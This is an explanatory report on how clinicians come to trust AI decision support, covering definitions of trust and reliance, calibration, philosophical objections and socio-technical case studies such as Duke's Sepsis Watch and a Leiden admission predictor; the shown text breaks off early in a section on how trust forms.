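# Clinicians' trust in AI advice: how it forms, how to calibrate it, and when it helps patients

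## What it means to trust AI advice in medicine

Clinicians' trust in AI advice is the willingness of doctors, nurses and other health professionals to depend on the output of artificial intelligence software when they make decisions about a patient. This software is a type of clinical decision support, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a specific patient. Research on this trust draws on psychology, medical ethics and human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. It addresses the problem that the tools are often right but sometimes wrong, and clinicians usually cannot tell in advance which.

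*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) discusses an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby in neonatal intensive care will develop late-onset sepsis, an infection that can kill. Suppose the algorithm reports a raised risk and recommends starting antibiotics now, before the baby has any symptoms. The physician can follow or reject the recommendation, and the baby either is or isn't developing sepsis, so there are four possible results.

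| | Physician follows the advice | Physician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (infection is coming) | Treatment starts before symptoms appear | Under-reliance: the infection gains time and treatment starts late |
| Advice is wrong (no infection is coming) | Over-reliance: the baby bears the side effects of antibiotics for nothing | The baby avoids needless drugs |

In real cases, physicians do not know which row they are in when they decide, and sometimes nobody finds out afterwards. If the baby gets antibiotics and stays well, either the drugs stopped an infection or there was none to stop. A physician can also follow only part of the advice, for example by taking blood for a culture and waiting for the result. Over-reliance in this sense describes only the outcome, so a physician who follows an excellent tool the one time it fails, with nothing in the chart to suggest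 the failure, has over-relied but may have acted reasonably.

### How the advice reaches the clinician

The sepsis warning is a risk score. Software combines vital signs, laboratory values and other entries in the record into a probability, then shows it as a number in the chart or, above some threshold, as an alert that interrupts the clinician. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare* (Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury, 2020) mentions an early example, the WAVE Clinical Platform, which uses vital signs to identify high-risk patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. A probability is hard to judge from one patient. If ten babies each have a 30% risk, about seven will stay well, and the score will have been correct for all ten. Only the recommendation to treat can turn out right or wrong for a particular baby.

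Image-reading software shows its advice to a radiologist, dermatologist or pathologist on the picture itself, as an outline around a suspicious area, a label such as "melanoma", or a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the result. The specialist can look at the same picture and form a view, which the neonatologist cannot do with a bare percentage. Some systems only move urgent scans to the front of the queue, so the radiologist gets no separate advice to accept or reject.

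A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, produces a written recommendation that may include possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and reasons. The clinician normally has to ask for it, so the answer depends on how the question is worded and which facts it leaves out. One reply may contain a dozen claims, and a physician can sensibly accept the diagnosis but reject the dose. Asking the same question again may also produce a different answer. Asan and colleagues considered such variability a general problem for trust in AI, since people come to trust rule-based software partly because the same input always gives the same output. The medical AI software that the FDA had approved when they wrote used "locked" algorithms, which are consistent in this way.

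### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely cited definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party expects the second to do something that matters, and is willing to depend on that whether or not it can monitor or control the second party. This definition separates trust, the willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it.

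People can cooperate without trusting each other. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who works with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, a nurse may follow an alert and start a sepsis protocol because hospital policy requires it, without trusting the alert at all. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Staff keep bad news from a boss who predictably punishes whoever brings it.

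Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues traced it to ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (following principles that person accepts). Ability is specific to a domain, so an employee trusted with technical analysis may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Similarly, software that reads adults' chest X-rays well may be unreliable on children's if it has never processed any.

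Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) applied the concept to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the agent shape this attitude, which leads to an intention to rely on the agent and then, unless something gets in the way, to reliance, the behaviour itself. Workload, lack of time and self-confidence can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. A physician may trust a sepsis alert but have no time to open it, or doubt the alert but follow it because they doubt their own judgement more.

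Lee and See also replaced the human virtues with properties that a machine can have. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use. To assess all three for the sepsis alert, a neonatologist could ask the vendor how many past alerts came before a real infection, which signs drive the score, and whether the developers had babies this premature in mind. Trust based on only one of these properties tends to be fragile.

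The two definitions differ slightly: Mayer and colleagues define trust as an intention, and Lee and See define it as the attitude that precedes the intention. The difference matters little in a clinic as long as nobody treats reliance as part of trust. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on another party or a tool when the outcome is important and uncertain. Reliance is what the person then does with the advice, which a questionnaire about attitudes does not measure.

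In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

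Disuse often starts with false alarms, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and false alarms often come from designers setting the alert threshold without considering how rare the condition is. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 preterm babies are heading for sepsis. An alert catches 16 of them but also goes off for one in ten of the other 980, so 98 of the 114 alerts are false. A nurse who learns to ignore the alerts will be right about six times in seven, but will miss correct warnings about 16 babies.

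Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so the cause of a clinician's bad decision may be an earlier design or management decision. This is one reason Asan and colleagues describe health care as a socio-technical system, in which people, tools, tasks and organisation affect one another.

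### Why more trust is not the goal

In *Between map and maze*, a review of 82 papers on trust in healthcare AI, Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026) observe that developers and hospitals tend to assume they must establish trust before a tool can work. This is partly right, because a tool that everybody ignores helps no one. But Asan and colleagues point out that a user with maximum trust accepts everything the system produces, including its errors. They propose "optimal trust", which keeps some scepticism on both sides, but concede that nobody knows how to quantify it.

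Simple arithmetic suggests that physicians' scepticism should be judged by which AI recommendations they reject, not how many. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right for 90 of them. A physician who follows all of it makes 90 correct decisions. A physician who rejects ten recommendations at random will, on average, reject nine correct ones and one wrong one, leaving 82 correct decisions. A third physician also rejects ten, but eight of those are among the tool's ten errors, so this physician makes 96 correct decisions.

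Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability, and specificity, which is whether trust applies to a particular function, situation or moment or to the system as a whole. Clinical work needs all three, so calibrated trust in medicine means trust that rises and falls with how reliable the advice is for the case at hand. Asan and colleagues cite a skin cancer model whose developers drew less than 5% of their training data from dark-skinned patients. A dermatologist could have the right level of trust in that model on average and still trust it far too much for a dark-skinned patient.

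Piehl and colleagues complain that papers on overtrust and undertrust imply a universal standard without addressing who decides how much trust is appropriate. The sepsis case partly supports them. Durán and Jongsma describe physicians who would give antibiotics on the prediction alone and others who would wait for symptoms, and both groups appeal to "safety first". The two groups disagree about whether an untreated infection or an unneeded drug is the worse mistake, even if they agree entirely on how reliable the algorithm is. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, treats over-trust and under-trust as symmetric failures. They are symmetric as departures from calibration, but the harms they cause need not be equal. A hospital can measure reliability, but better statistics will not settle when a reliable warning justifies treatment, because that also depends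 on values.

### Can a clinician trust a machine?

This report has so far used "trust" for an attitude towards software, which some philosophers think is a mistake. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt make this objection in a short 2019 article, *Why we cannot trust artificial intelligence in medicine*. Hatherley (2020) argues for the same conclusion in full in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, starting from two cases that separate trust from reliance. A thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again, but doesn't trust her. A man in chronic pain both relies on and trusts the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years, and is confident that she will help.

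Hatherley finds two explanations of the difference in the philosophical literature. The first is that trust involves the other person's motives, such as a doctor's goodwill towards the patient, or a doctor's concern for the patient's interests because they are the patient's. The second is that trust involves what a person ought to do, so that it creates an obligation and whoever breaks it deserves blame. AI meets neither condition, because it has no motives and, if it misses a fatal diagnosis, people will blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Confidence isn't enough for trust, since a person can be certain that the sun will rise without trusting it to. Hatherley would therefore replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the "rational" account of trust, the only one that AI satisfies,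 is really an account of reliance.

The argument is strong against the idea that a sepsis alert can betray a physician. Mayer and colleagues would have agreed with some of it, since they limited their definition of trust to a party whom the truster perceives "to act and react with volition". The argument is weaker as a reason to stop using the word "trust" for AI. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) grants that an algorithm holds no commitments, but adopts a less demanding definition from Ferrario and colleagues, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while relaxing one's monitoring and control of whatever makes it reliable. This psychological state has real consequences and requires no goodwill from the machine. Simion and Kelp go further, according to *Beyond the algorithm* (2026). They derive an AI's obligations from its function, meaning what its designers intended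 and what its record of success has established, and consider it trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to fulfil them. This gives a standard that the machine can fail to meet, but does not make anyone answerable for the failure.

Durán and Jongsma ask what could justify a physician in believing the output of a black box, an algorithm whose inner workings no human can follow. They argue that the usual answer, transparency through a second program that explains the first, only moves the problem, because the second program is opaque too. A heatmap it produces may look persuasive, but the physician has no independent reason to think that it shows what the first program did.

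Their alternative is computational reliabilism. Physicians are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence for such a process comes from four sources:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model;
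- the history of successful and failed implementations;
- expert knowledge.

Transparency may be another indicator of trustworthiness. Reliability can also differ between sites. For example, Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer treatment adviser, performed differently in Copenhagen than at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York.

Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that a justified belief that the baby is at risk does not yet justify giving antibiotics, because the physician still has to weigh harms and values. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of their argument compelling but still saw reasons for fear, starting with this gap between justified belief and justified action. Reliabilism can also justify trust in a process that is right most of the time, but it gives physicians little help in judging whether a particular alert is one of the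 exceptions. It therefore supports a general level of trust more than calibrated trust.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Durán and Jongsma's idea of trusting a result is close to Hatherley's idea of relying on it, and he does not object to relying on a reliable system. They still disagree about obligation and blame. One reply is to look for both in the people who develop and regulate the tool, who have motives and can break promises. Hatherley's argument does not address this reply because he sets aside trust in groups and institutions at the start. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of AI in the diagnosis of rare disease, shares the worry about category mistakes but takes up a suggestion by Starke and colleagues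 that trust in a tool can be indirect trust in its developers and regulators.

They can also fail to deserve trust. According to *Before and beyond trust*, asking the public for trust was counterproductive in the case of care.data, a scheme for sharing English patients' records, because people doubted that they had good reason to give it.

### What each view would change in practice

If Hatherley is right, a hospital about to install the sepsis alert should first change its training. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* concludes that, on his view, a course in "calibrated trust" teaches a confused idea. Staff should learn when to rely on the alert, and the baby's parents should be able to trust a named clinician who answers for the decision. If Durán and Jongsma are right, the hospital can justifiably buy an opaque model, provided there is good evidence that it is reliable in units like its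 own. Money for an explanation screen might be better spent on validation, and the decision to treat would still require deliberation.

The institutional reply also raises the questions of whether the vendor discloses failures at other hospitals and whether it warns customers before changing the model. Neither can be judged from a good accuracy figure.

All three views require evidence that the alert is reliable, and none supports a campaign simply to make staff trust it more. An international panel also agreed in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) that only warranted trust should be promoted. Under Ferrario and colleagues' definition, the unit would also have to decide which checks on the alert the bedside staff may relax once they trust it, and who will continue them.

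## Mapping the care system in which trust arises

A hospital needs to know who receives a sepsis alert, whom that person has to persuade, and what work the next person must interrupt to respond before it can decide who should keep checking the alert. These arrangements also influence how much clinicians rely on the alert. Trust is an attitude that a person holds, but when researchers call it a property of a system, they mean that the same clinician will rely on the same model more or less when the staffing, alert routing, colleagues or rules change.

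At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, for example, earlier automatic warnings of deterioration caused alarm fatigue and did not improve outcomes. For its next tool, a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch, the hospital sent the output to a nurse, who read the patient's chart and then phoned the emergency physician. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven of the physicians and eight of the nurses. The physicians said they were more likely to ignore alerts in the electronic record, whereas a phone call got their attention at once. They also complained that the calls interrupted them. Comparing Sepsis Watch with the earlier warnings does not isolate the effect of routing alerts through a nurse, because the model also changed. How the physicians responded to alerts and calls was also self-reported.

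The nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than the physicians did, although both groups received the same predictions. The nurses had trained on it in person, used it on shift and received figures on the programme's success. Most physicians had heard about it in meetings and by email, and they encountered it mainly through phone calls about patients they had often already examined. Three of the eight nurses had helped to design the programme, compared with one of the seven physicians. Any of these differences could explain the gap in trust.

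In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) propose that analysts treat an AI tool as a socio-technical system and list the people involved, their interactions with the AI and the rules that govern those interactions. Their example is software for detecting small fractures on X-rays in an orthopaedic clinic. A data scientist checks its performance on batches of images, a clinician discusses one image with a patient, and a surgeon uses the result to plan treatment. A single score for "trust in the AI" would have to combine all these relationships, and it could change if the clinic gave the software a different role.

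### SEIPS

The best-known way to describe such a system in health care is the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety model, or SEIPS, which Carayon, Schoofs Hundt and Karsh (2006) and their co-workers presented in *Work system design for patient safety*. It extends Avedis Donabedian's scheme for assessing care, in which structure affects process and process affects outcome. In SEIPS the structure is a "work system" with five interacting parts:

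- **Person.** The individual at the centre, who may be a nurse, a physician, another employee or the patient.
- **Tasks.** For a sepsis alert, these include reading the chart, making the call, drawing blood and giving antibiotics.
- **Tools and technologies.** The model, the screen that displays it, the phone and the electronic record.
- **Physical environment.** Layout, noise, lighting and the distance between the person who sees the alert and the patient.
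- **Organisation.** Staffing, teamwork, culture, procedures and the division of authority.

The work system shapes how staff carry out the work, which SEIPS calls processes. These include supporting work such as maintenance and supply as well as care itself. A correct alert that clinicians promptly believe still won't help the patient if the unit has run out of the antibiotic. Processes produce outcomes for patients, for staff (stress, injury, job satisfaction) and for the organisation (staff turnover, finances). Arrows in the model also run back from outcomes, because bad results should lead managers to redesign the work. NHS England's *SEIPS quick reference and work system explorer* (2022) stresses that work systems and processes constantly adapt.

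Carayon and colleagues use the idea of balance to explain why skill alone does not guarantee good care. The same nurse with the same heavy patient load may do well on a unit where colleagues help and the equipment works, but badly on a unit with neither. Balance also matters between people, since relieving one person can burden another. When hospitals trained nurses to insert a certain type of central venous catheter, they relieved physicians of a slow procedure, but requests for the catheters grew, which could increase the nurses' workload. Having a nurse screen alerts for a physician could also save the physician time while adding to the nurse's work.

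Later versions added the work that patients and families do, and then the patient's journey over time and between places. Holden and Carayon (2021), in *SEIPS 101 and seven simple SEIPS tools*, simplify the model for everyday use. Their work system consists of people, tools, tasks and physical, socio-organisational and external environments. The external environment includes law, regulation and money. They provide simple tools for describing the system, including a map of the people involved and a checklist of what helps or hinders each part. They acknowledge that these tools still need validation.

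### Sittig and Singh's eight dimensions

Models like SEIPS put all technology into one component. In *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology*, Sittig and Singh objected that this leads to conclusions such as "clinicians struggled with the new technology", which don't show what to repair. They divided the system into eight dimensions and insisted that nobody should study any of them in isolation.

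| Dimension | What it covers | A question about a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Computers, networks, power, the programs that run them | Does the alert arrive when the network is slow? |
| Clinical content | Data, vocabulary and the logic that triggers alerts | Which entries in the record raise the score? |
| Human–computer interface | Everything users see, touch or hear | Must the nurse open a separate screen? |
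| People | Developers, trainers, clinicians, patients | Who can explain the score to a doubtful physician? |
| Workflow and communication | The steps and exchanges that get care to the patient | Who phones whom, and what if nobody answers? |
| Internal organisation | Policies, procedures, culture, budgets | May a nurse start the protocol without a physician? |
| External rules and pressures | Law, regulation, payment | Does a regulator publish the hospital's sepsis results? |
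| Measurement and monitoring | Availability, use, effects, unintended consequences | Who counts the alerts that staff override? |

Sittig and Singh describe a case that shows why the finer division matters for studying trust. In one health system, clinicians took no follow-up action on almost 40% of the results of a test for hidden blood in the stool, despite automatic notification. Part of the cause was a configuration error that stopped some of the results from being sent, but a manager could easily have concluded that clinicians didn't take the notifications seriously. In another study, of more than 2,500 alerts about abnormal results, clinicians never opened 18.1% of the laboratory alerts and 10.2% of the imaging alerts. But 7–8% of alerts lacked timely follow-up whether or not anyone had opened them, so getting a clinician to read an alert did not solve the whole problem.

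SEIPS covers several things that the eight dimensions treat only briefly. It makes the physical environment a separate component, whereas Sittig and Singh address it mainly through hardware and interface ergonomics. It also counts harm to staff as an outcome in its own right, so a sepsis programme that saved patients by exhausting its nurses would be a partial failure. Sittig and Singh distinguish a faulty data feed from a confusing screen, and they include measurement as part of the system. The 2006 version of SEIPS has no separate component for outside regulation, but Holden and Carayon's version adds one.

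Only machine-learning tools derive their behaviour from past patients' records, and neither model has an obvious place for this. An analyst can enter the training data under "clinical content" or "tools", but has to remember to do it. *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics* (2025) reports wide use of SEIPS for electronic records, infusion pumps and remote intensive care, but *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Choudhury, 2022) found no study that had applied it to AI. Analysts can sensibly use SEIPS to find the people and the consequences, and then use the eight dimensions to locate a fault.

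### Drawing the map for a sepsis alert

Holden and Carayon reckon that the possible combinations of people, tools and tasks in one hospital service run into the millions, so a map of an entire hospital would be useless. They advise analysts to keep to the relevant combinations. To find these, the analyst starts from one decision, which for a sepsis alert could be whether a patient in the emergency department gets antibiotics within three hours. The analyst then asks who must do something for that to happen and what each of them needs from somebody else.

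*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch in enough detail to map the care system around it. The system went live on 5 November 2018 in an emergency department with about 200 visits a day. Every hour a deep learning model updated each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and every five minutes a separate program checked who already met the criteria for sepsis. A nurse from the rapid response team, which looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, used a tablet that showed each patient as a coloured card: black for sepsis, red for high risk, and orange and yellow for lower risk. On an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and about seven more were at high risk. The nurse reviewed each of these patients' charts and called the attending physician, the senior doctor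 responsible. If the physician agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse tracked whether the emergency staff completed the recommended tests and treatments.

| Who depends | On whom, and for what | What went wrong or could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response nurse | Emergency staff, for up-to-date notes and measurements | Nurses sometimes delayed a call until more information appeared in the chart |
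| Rapid response nurse | Emergency physician, to take the call and examine the patient | A physician busy with a resuscitation could be out of reach for an hour or two |
| Emergency physician | Rapid response nurse, to screen out pointless alerts | Calls about patients already under treatment brought no new information |
| Emergency physician | Bedside nurse, to give the antibiotics | The message could get lost between the physician, the trainee doctors and the nurses |
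| All clinical staff | Engineers and the record vendor, for a working data feed | On one occasion in the six-month pilot the data did not update |
| Engineers | Frontline staff, to report faults and bad predictions | Without reports, they see the model's inputs and outputs but not the missed patient |
| Patient | Everyone above | The patient usually cannot tell which link has failed |

Some people and organisations influence the decision without handling alerts. A governance committee of nurses, physicians and administrators approved changes and received weekly figures. The federal agency that runs Medicare measured how often hospitals completed the sepsis treatments on time and was moving towards publishing the results, so Duke had reasons beyond the individual patient to care about the three-hour mark.

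Mapping the connections between staff shows where an extra person slows communication. At first the rapid response nurse passed treatment reminders to the charge nurse managing arrivals, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The team soon had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. The map also shows missing connections. Rapid response nurses and emergency physicians had hardly worked together before, and one nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that it would be hard to recommend antibiotics to physicians who didn't know who she was or what she did. In the four weeks before the launch, the project team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between these groups. The statisticians stayed mostly out of sight, and clinicians promoted the tool to their peers. A physician's trust in the alert therefore depended partly on trust in a colleague, which a questionnaire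 about the software would not measure.

### Two feedback loops

A list of dependencies is static. The map becomes more useful once it includes chains of effects that return to their starting point.

The first chain begins with false alarms, which, as Parasuraman and Riley warned, lead people to neglect a tool. Staff then respond late to correct alerts, and some patients with sepsis get worse before treatment. If managers lower the alert threshold to catch such patients sooner, they add false alarms and the staff's attention drops again. Duke weakened this loop in two places. The team chose a threshold meant to give one nurse no more than four high-risk alerts an hour, and the nurse screened out false alarms before they reached the physicians. Nurses also grouped several patients into one call and avoided calling just before a change of shift. After the interviews, the programme stopped requiring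 calls about patients whose physicians had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

The model could identify many patients within an hour of arrival, but screening lost some of that time advantage when a nurse waited for more entries in the chart. Whether screening is worth the delay depends on how many false alarms the nurse removes and how long that takes.

Another hospital system's experience gives the arrangement some support. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (2024), nurses received the alerts and passed on about 55% of them to physicians. The designers chose nurses because they open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and never open the chart containing the alert. Patients whose nurses notified a physician were more likely to get timely antibiotics. This could be because the routing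 works, or because nurses passed on the alerts about the patients who looked most ill.

The second loop runs through the medical record. Sepsis Watch used vital signs, laboratory values and actions clinicians take when they suspect an infection, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, which rises in the blood in severe sepsis. Including these actions made the predictions more accurate, but it also meant that when a physician acted on a suspicion, the recorded action could raise the patient's score and trigger an alert. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues that a call from Sepsis Watch reliably came an hour after any order for blood cultures. That is one person's impression, but the design makes such a pattern likely.

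A physician who notices that the alert repeats what they already think may dismiss it, while one who doesn't notice may take it for an independent second opinion and become overconfident. In both cases, the model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much new information the alert gives the physician.

Over time, the same loop can also distort the data used to train the next version of the model. An alert prompts tests and antibiotics, and some of the patients who get them never develop sepsis. The record doesn't show whether early treatment saved these patients or they were never in danger. Sendak and colleagues warn that anyone who retrains the model has to account for this, and they say the methods for doing so are unsettled.

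Their paper doesn't show whether Sepsis Watch helped patients. It reports that before the launch, 62% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within three hours and 51% received the full set of three-hour measures. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025), mistakenly presents the baseline antibiotic figure as evidence of improvement. Sendak and colleagues do show that a hospital could keep such a system in continuous use for a six-month pilot, with about 8,000 hours of staff time.

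### When the surroundings decide

An older deployment in Thailand had less room to adapt. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) followed Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in 11 clinics where nurses photographed patients' eyes. The software did not grade poor-quality images, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics had no room that they could darken properly. Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey for someone whose eyes looked normal to the nurse. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, mainly because they objected to the burden this rule put on patients rather than because they doubted the software's diagnoses.

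In a more recent case, Raven, de Hond and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, evaluated a tool that predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. They studied it at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands, whose emergency department has about 23,000 visits a year. The tool updated each patient's probability of admission every five minutes and remained accurate and well calibrated in live use. Clinicians had helped design the interface, but after four months about half of the 25 staff who answered a survey said they rarely used the tool, and 17% said they never had.

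A high probability of admission did not reserve a bed or start any other action. Nurses saw the forecasts as useful for planning but had no authority to admit patients. Physicians could admit them but waited for test results or a specialist's agreement. The receiving wards were often full and no coordinator had the power to find a bed, so patients could be stuck even when the forecast was early and correct. Staff also had to open the dashboard separately from the patient record. The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours rose from 19.8% to 26.1%, but the researchers could not attribute this to the tool, since few people used it and the mix of patients had changed. After adjustment, they found no significant association between the tool and length of stay.

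This should not be classed as distrust, because staff had no particular reason to doubt the predictions and, after using the tool, cared less about seeing which factors had produced them. They also became less convinced that such a dashboard could support daily work, and less afraid that AI would replace them. Better explanations or a more accurate model would have helped little. It is harder to say how much full wards and the extra login each contributed, because all the obstacles were present at once and 25 survey answers cannot separate their effects. The clinicians had also asked for a tool without fixed decision rules, so the missing link between forecast and action was partly their choice.

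### What research on trust leaves out

Cases like Leiden are easy to miss in a literature that looks mainly at the user and the software. Piehl and colleagues searched six databases for work published between 2015 and January 2025, screened 1,253 publications and analysed the 82 that dealt in substance with health professionals' trust in AI. They sorted these into five overlapping conceptions:

- Trust follows from principles that the AI satisfies, such as transparency or validation (30 papers).
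- Trust is a belief in the AI's abilities (12 papers) or an attitude of willingness towards it (19).
- Trust divides into two opposed kinds, for example rational and emotional, or is set against mere reliance (7).
- Trust is a mechanism that lets people act under uncertainty by accepting vulnerability (11).
- Trust arises in relationships among people, institutions and technology (15).

Piehl and colleagues count 66 of the 82 papers as leaving out the socio-technical system around the tool. The exact number calls for some caution because one researcher did most of the screening, and readers could disagree about whether a paper "takes the system into account". The review also excluded papers solely about trust between humans, which, as Piehl and colleagues acknowledge, may have removed some of the relational research. Even so, papers that leave out the system would remain a majority unless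 at least 25 of the 66 were reclassified. Browne, Bakker and colleagues had made a similar complaint from practice in *Trust in Clinical AI* (2022), arguing that efforts to calibrate clinicians' trust should cover the whole process of deployment and not just explanations on a screen.

### Does calibration need a fixed and neutral standard?

Piehl and colleagues go further and criticise the idea of calibration itself. They argue that it assumes trustworthiness is a stable property of the AI that can be measured objectively, so that clinicians can adjust their trust to match.

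They are right that reliability is not stable. The sepsis map shows that it changes with the threshold, the habits of the people who fill in the record and the effects of earlier alerts. This is a reason to measure reliability again where the AI is used, but it is not an objection to calibrated trust, which is meant to change as reliability does.

The objection that the standard is not neutral is stronger. Medicine has no gold standard for diagnosing sepsis. Duke's team chose criteria that matched the federal quality measure and set the time windows in committee. They prioritized the share of alerts that would prove correct and were willing to give up some interpretability to raise it. Another hospital could define sepsis differently and find the same model more or less reliable on the same patients. So a statement like "the alert is right 60% of the time" is incomplete without a definition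 of "right", the patients included and the period covered, and those choices reflect the interests of whoever made them.

But Piehl and colleagues also write that stable trustworthiness does not exist apart from the human assessments that enact it. Taken literally, this goes too far, because it implies that a ward that agreed to trust a useless alert could not be mistaken. Duke's clinicians could have argued for months about the definition of sepsis, but once they had settled it, they could count how many high-risk patients went on to meet it within four hours. Calibration needs a standard that people have stated openly and can revise, even if that standard reflects their values.

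A practical difficulty supports the critics better than their philosophical point does. According to Benk and colleagues, before comparing trust with trustworthiness, a researcher must choose the functions that the AI must maintain, measure how reliably it maintains them, and measure people's trust. They judged that the field had managed this only for simple cases, such as a stated accuracy or a confidence score. A sepsis alert that passes through two nurses and a physician is more complex than these cases.

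### Does a systems account predict anything?

The opposite complaint is that system-level analysis can explain any outcome, because with eight dimensions and unlimited interactions, some explanation will always fit. An analyst can blame the workflow if staff ignore an alert and the culture if they follow it too readily. Sittig and Singh leave themselves open to this complaint when they say that small changes sometimes have small effects and sometimes large ones, in ways that often look random, since neither result could then count against their theory.

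As a criticism of SEIPS and the eight dimensions this is largely correct. They are checklists for finding causes, and a checklist can be useful without being true or false. It is not a fair criticism of a particular map, because a map with named people and arrows commits its author to expectations that could turn out wrong. The cases above suggest several:

- **Routing.** Suppose a hospital keeps the model and threshold the same and randomly assigns alerts either to the physician's screen or to a nurse who screens them and calls. Patients with sepsis should get antibiotics sooner in the second group. If they don't, the nurse's delay has cancelled the benefit of the call, or routing matters less than Duke's physicians believed.
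- **False alarms.** Removing a large share of the false alerts should shorten the response to the correct ones, without any new training. If response times stay the same for months, inattention was not the cause of the delay.
- **Echoes.** Alerts that follow a physician's own order for blood cultures should change treatment less often than alerts that precede any sign of suspicion. Equal effects would count against the idea that physicians discount the former as old news.
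- **Capacity.** In a hospital with full wards, a more accurate admission predictor should not shorten stays, while giving someone the authority and the beds to act on the existing one should. A shorter stay from accuracy alone would refute this reading of Leiden.

None of these tests addresses the central claim that reliance varies with the care system even when the clinician and the model stay the same. To test it, a researcher would need clinicians who work in two departments with the same tool but different staffing or rules, and would compare how often each clinician follows the advice in each department for similar patients. If a physician who overrides a third of alerts in one department overrides about a third in the other, and colleagues are as consistent, then reliance depends on the person more than the system. Hospitals should then focus on how individuals learn to trust or doubt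 a tool, and much less on redesigning the work around them. The interviews at Duke and the survey in Leiden suggest instead that reliance depends on the system, but neither followed the same clinician from one system into another.

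## How clinicians come to trust or doubt a tool

Clinicians usually have some opinion of an AI tool before it has advised them on a single patient. That opinion then shifts with the patient in front of them and with what happens after they follow or reject the advice. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir separated these influences in a 2015 review of research on trust in automation. They distinguish three layers of trust:

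- **Dispositional trust** is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Culture, age and personality all affect it.
- **Situational trust** depends on the circumstances, such as the risk and difficulty of the task, the workload and the person's confidence in their own judgement.
- **Learned trust** comes from what the person knows about this particular system, at first by reputation and later from using it.

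A neonatologist who dislikes computers may still follow a sepsis alert at four in the morning when six admissions are waiting, and may stop following it after it has been wrong about three babies. A hospital can do little about the dislike, but it has some control over the workload and the most control over what the neonatologist learns about the alert.

### Before the first recommendation

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. Thirty-one called AI "helpful but supplementary", 13 called it "transformative and essential", and only two thought it potentially disruptive. But 35 of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice, so most of these answers reflect general attitudes to AI. The respondents were also volunteers,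 who may have had stronger views than their colleagues.

A clinician's general attitude to AI may be a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 physicians an attitude questionnaire after an experiment in which an AI had labelled patients for them. Physicians with a more positive attitude to AI tended to rate that AI as more reliable (a correlation of 0.37). Yet neither the attitude nor the rating significantly predicted how closely their treatment decisions followed the labels. A sample of that size could miss a weak relationship, but the result gives hospitals little reason to sort staff into enthusiasts and sceptics.

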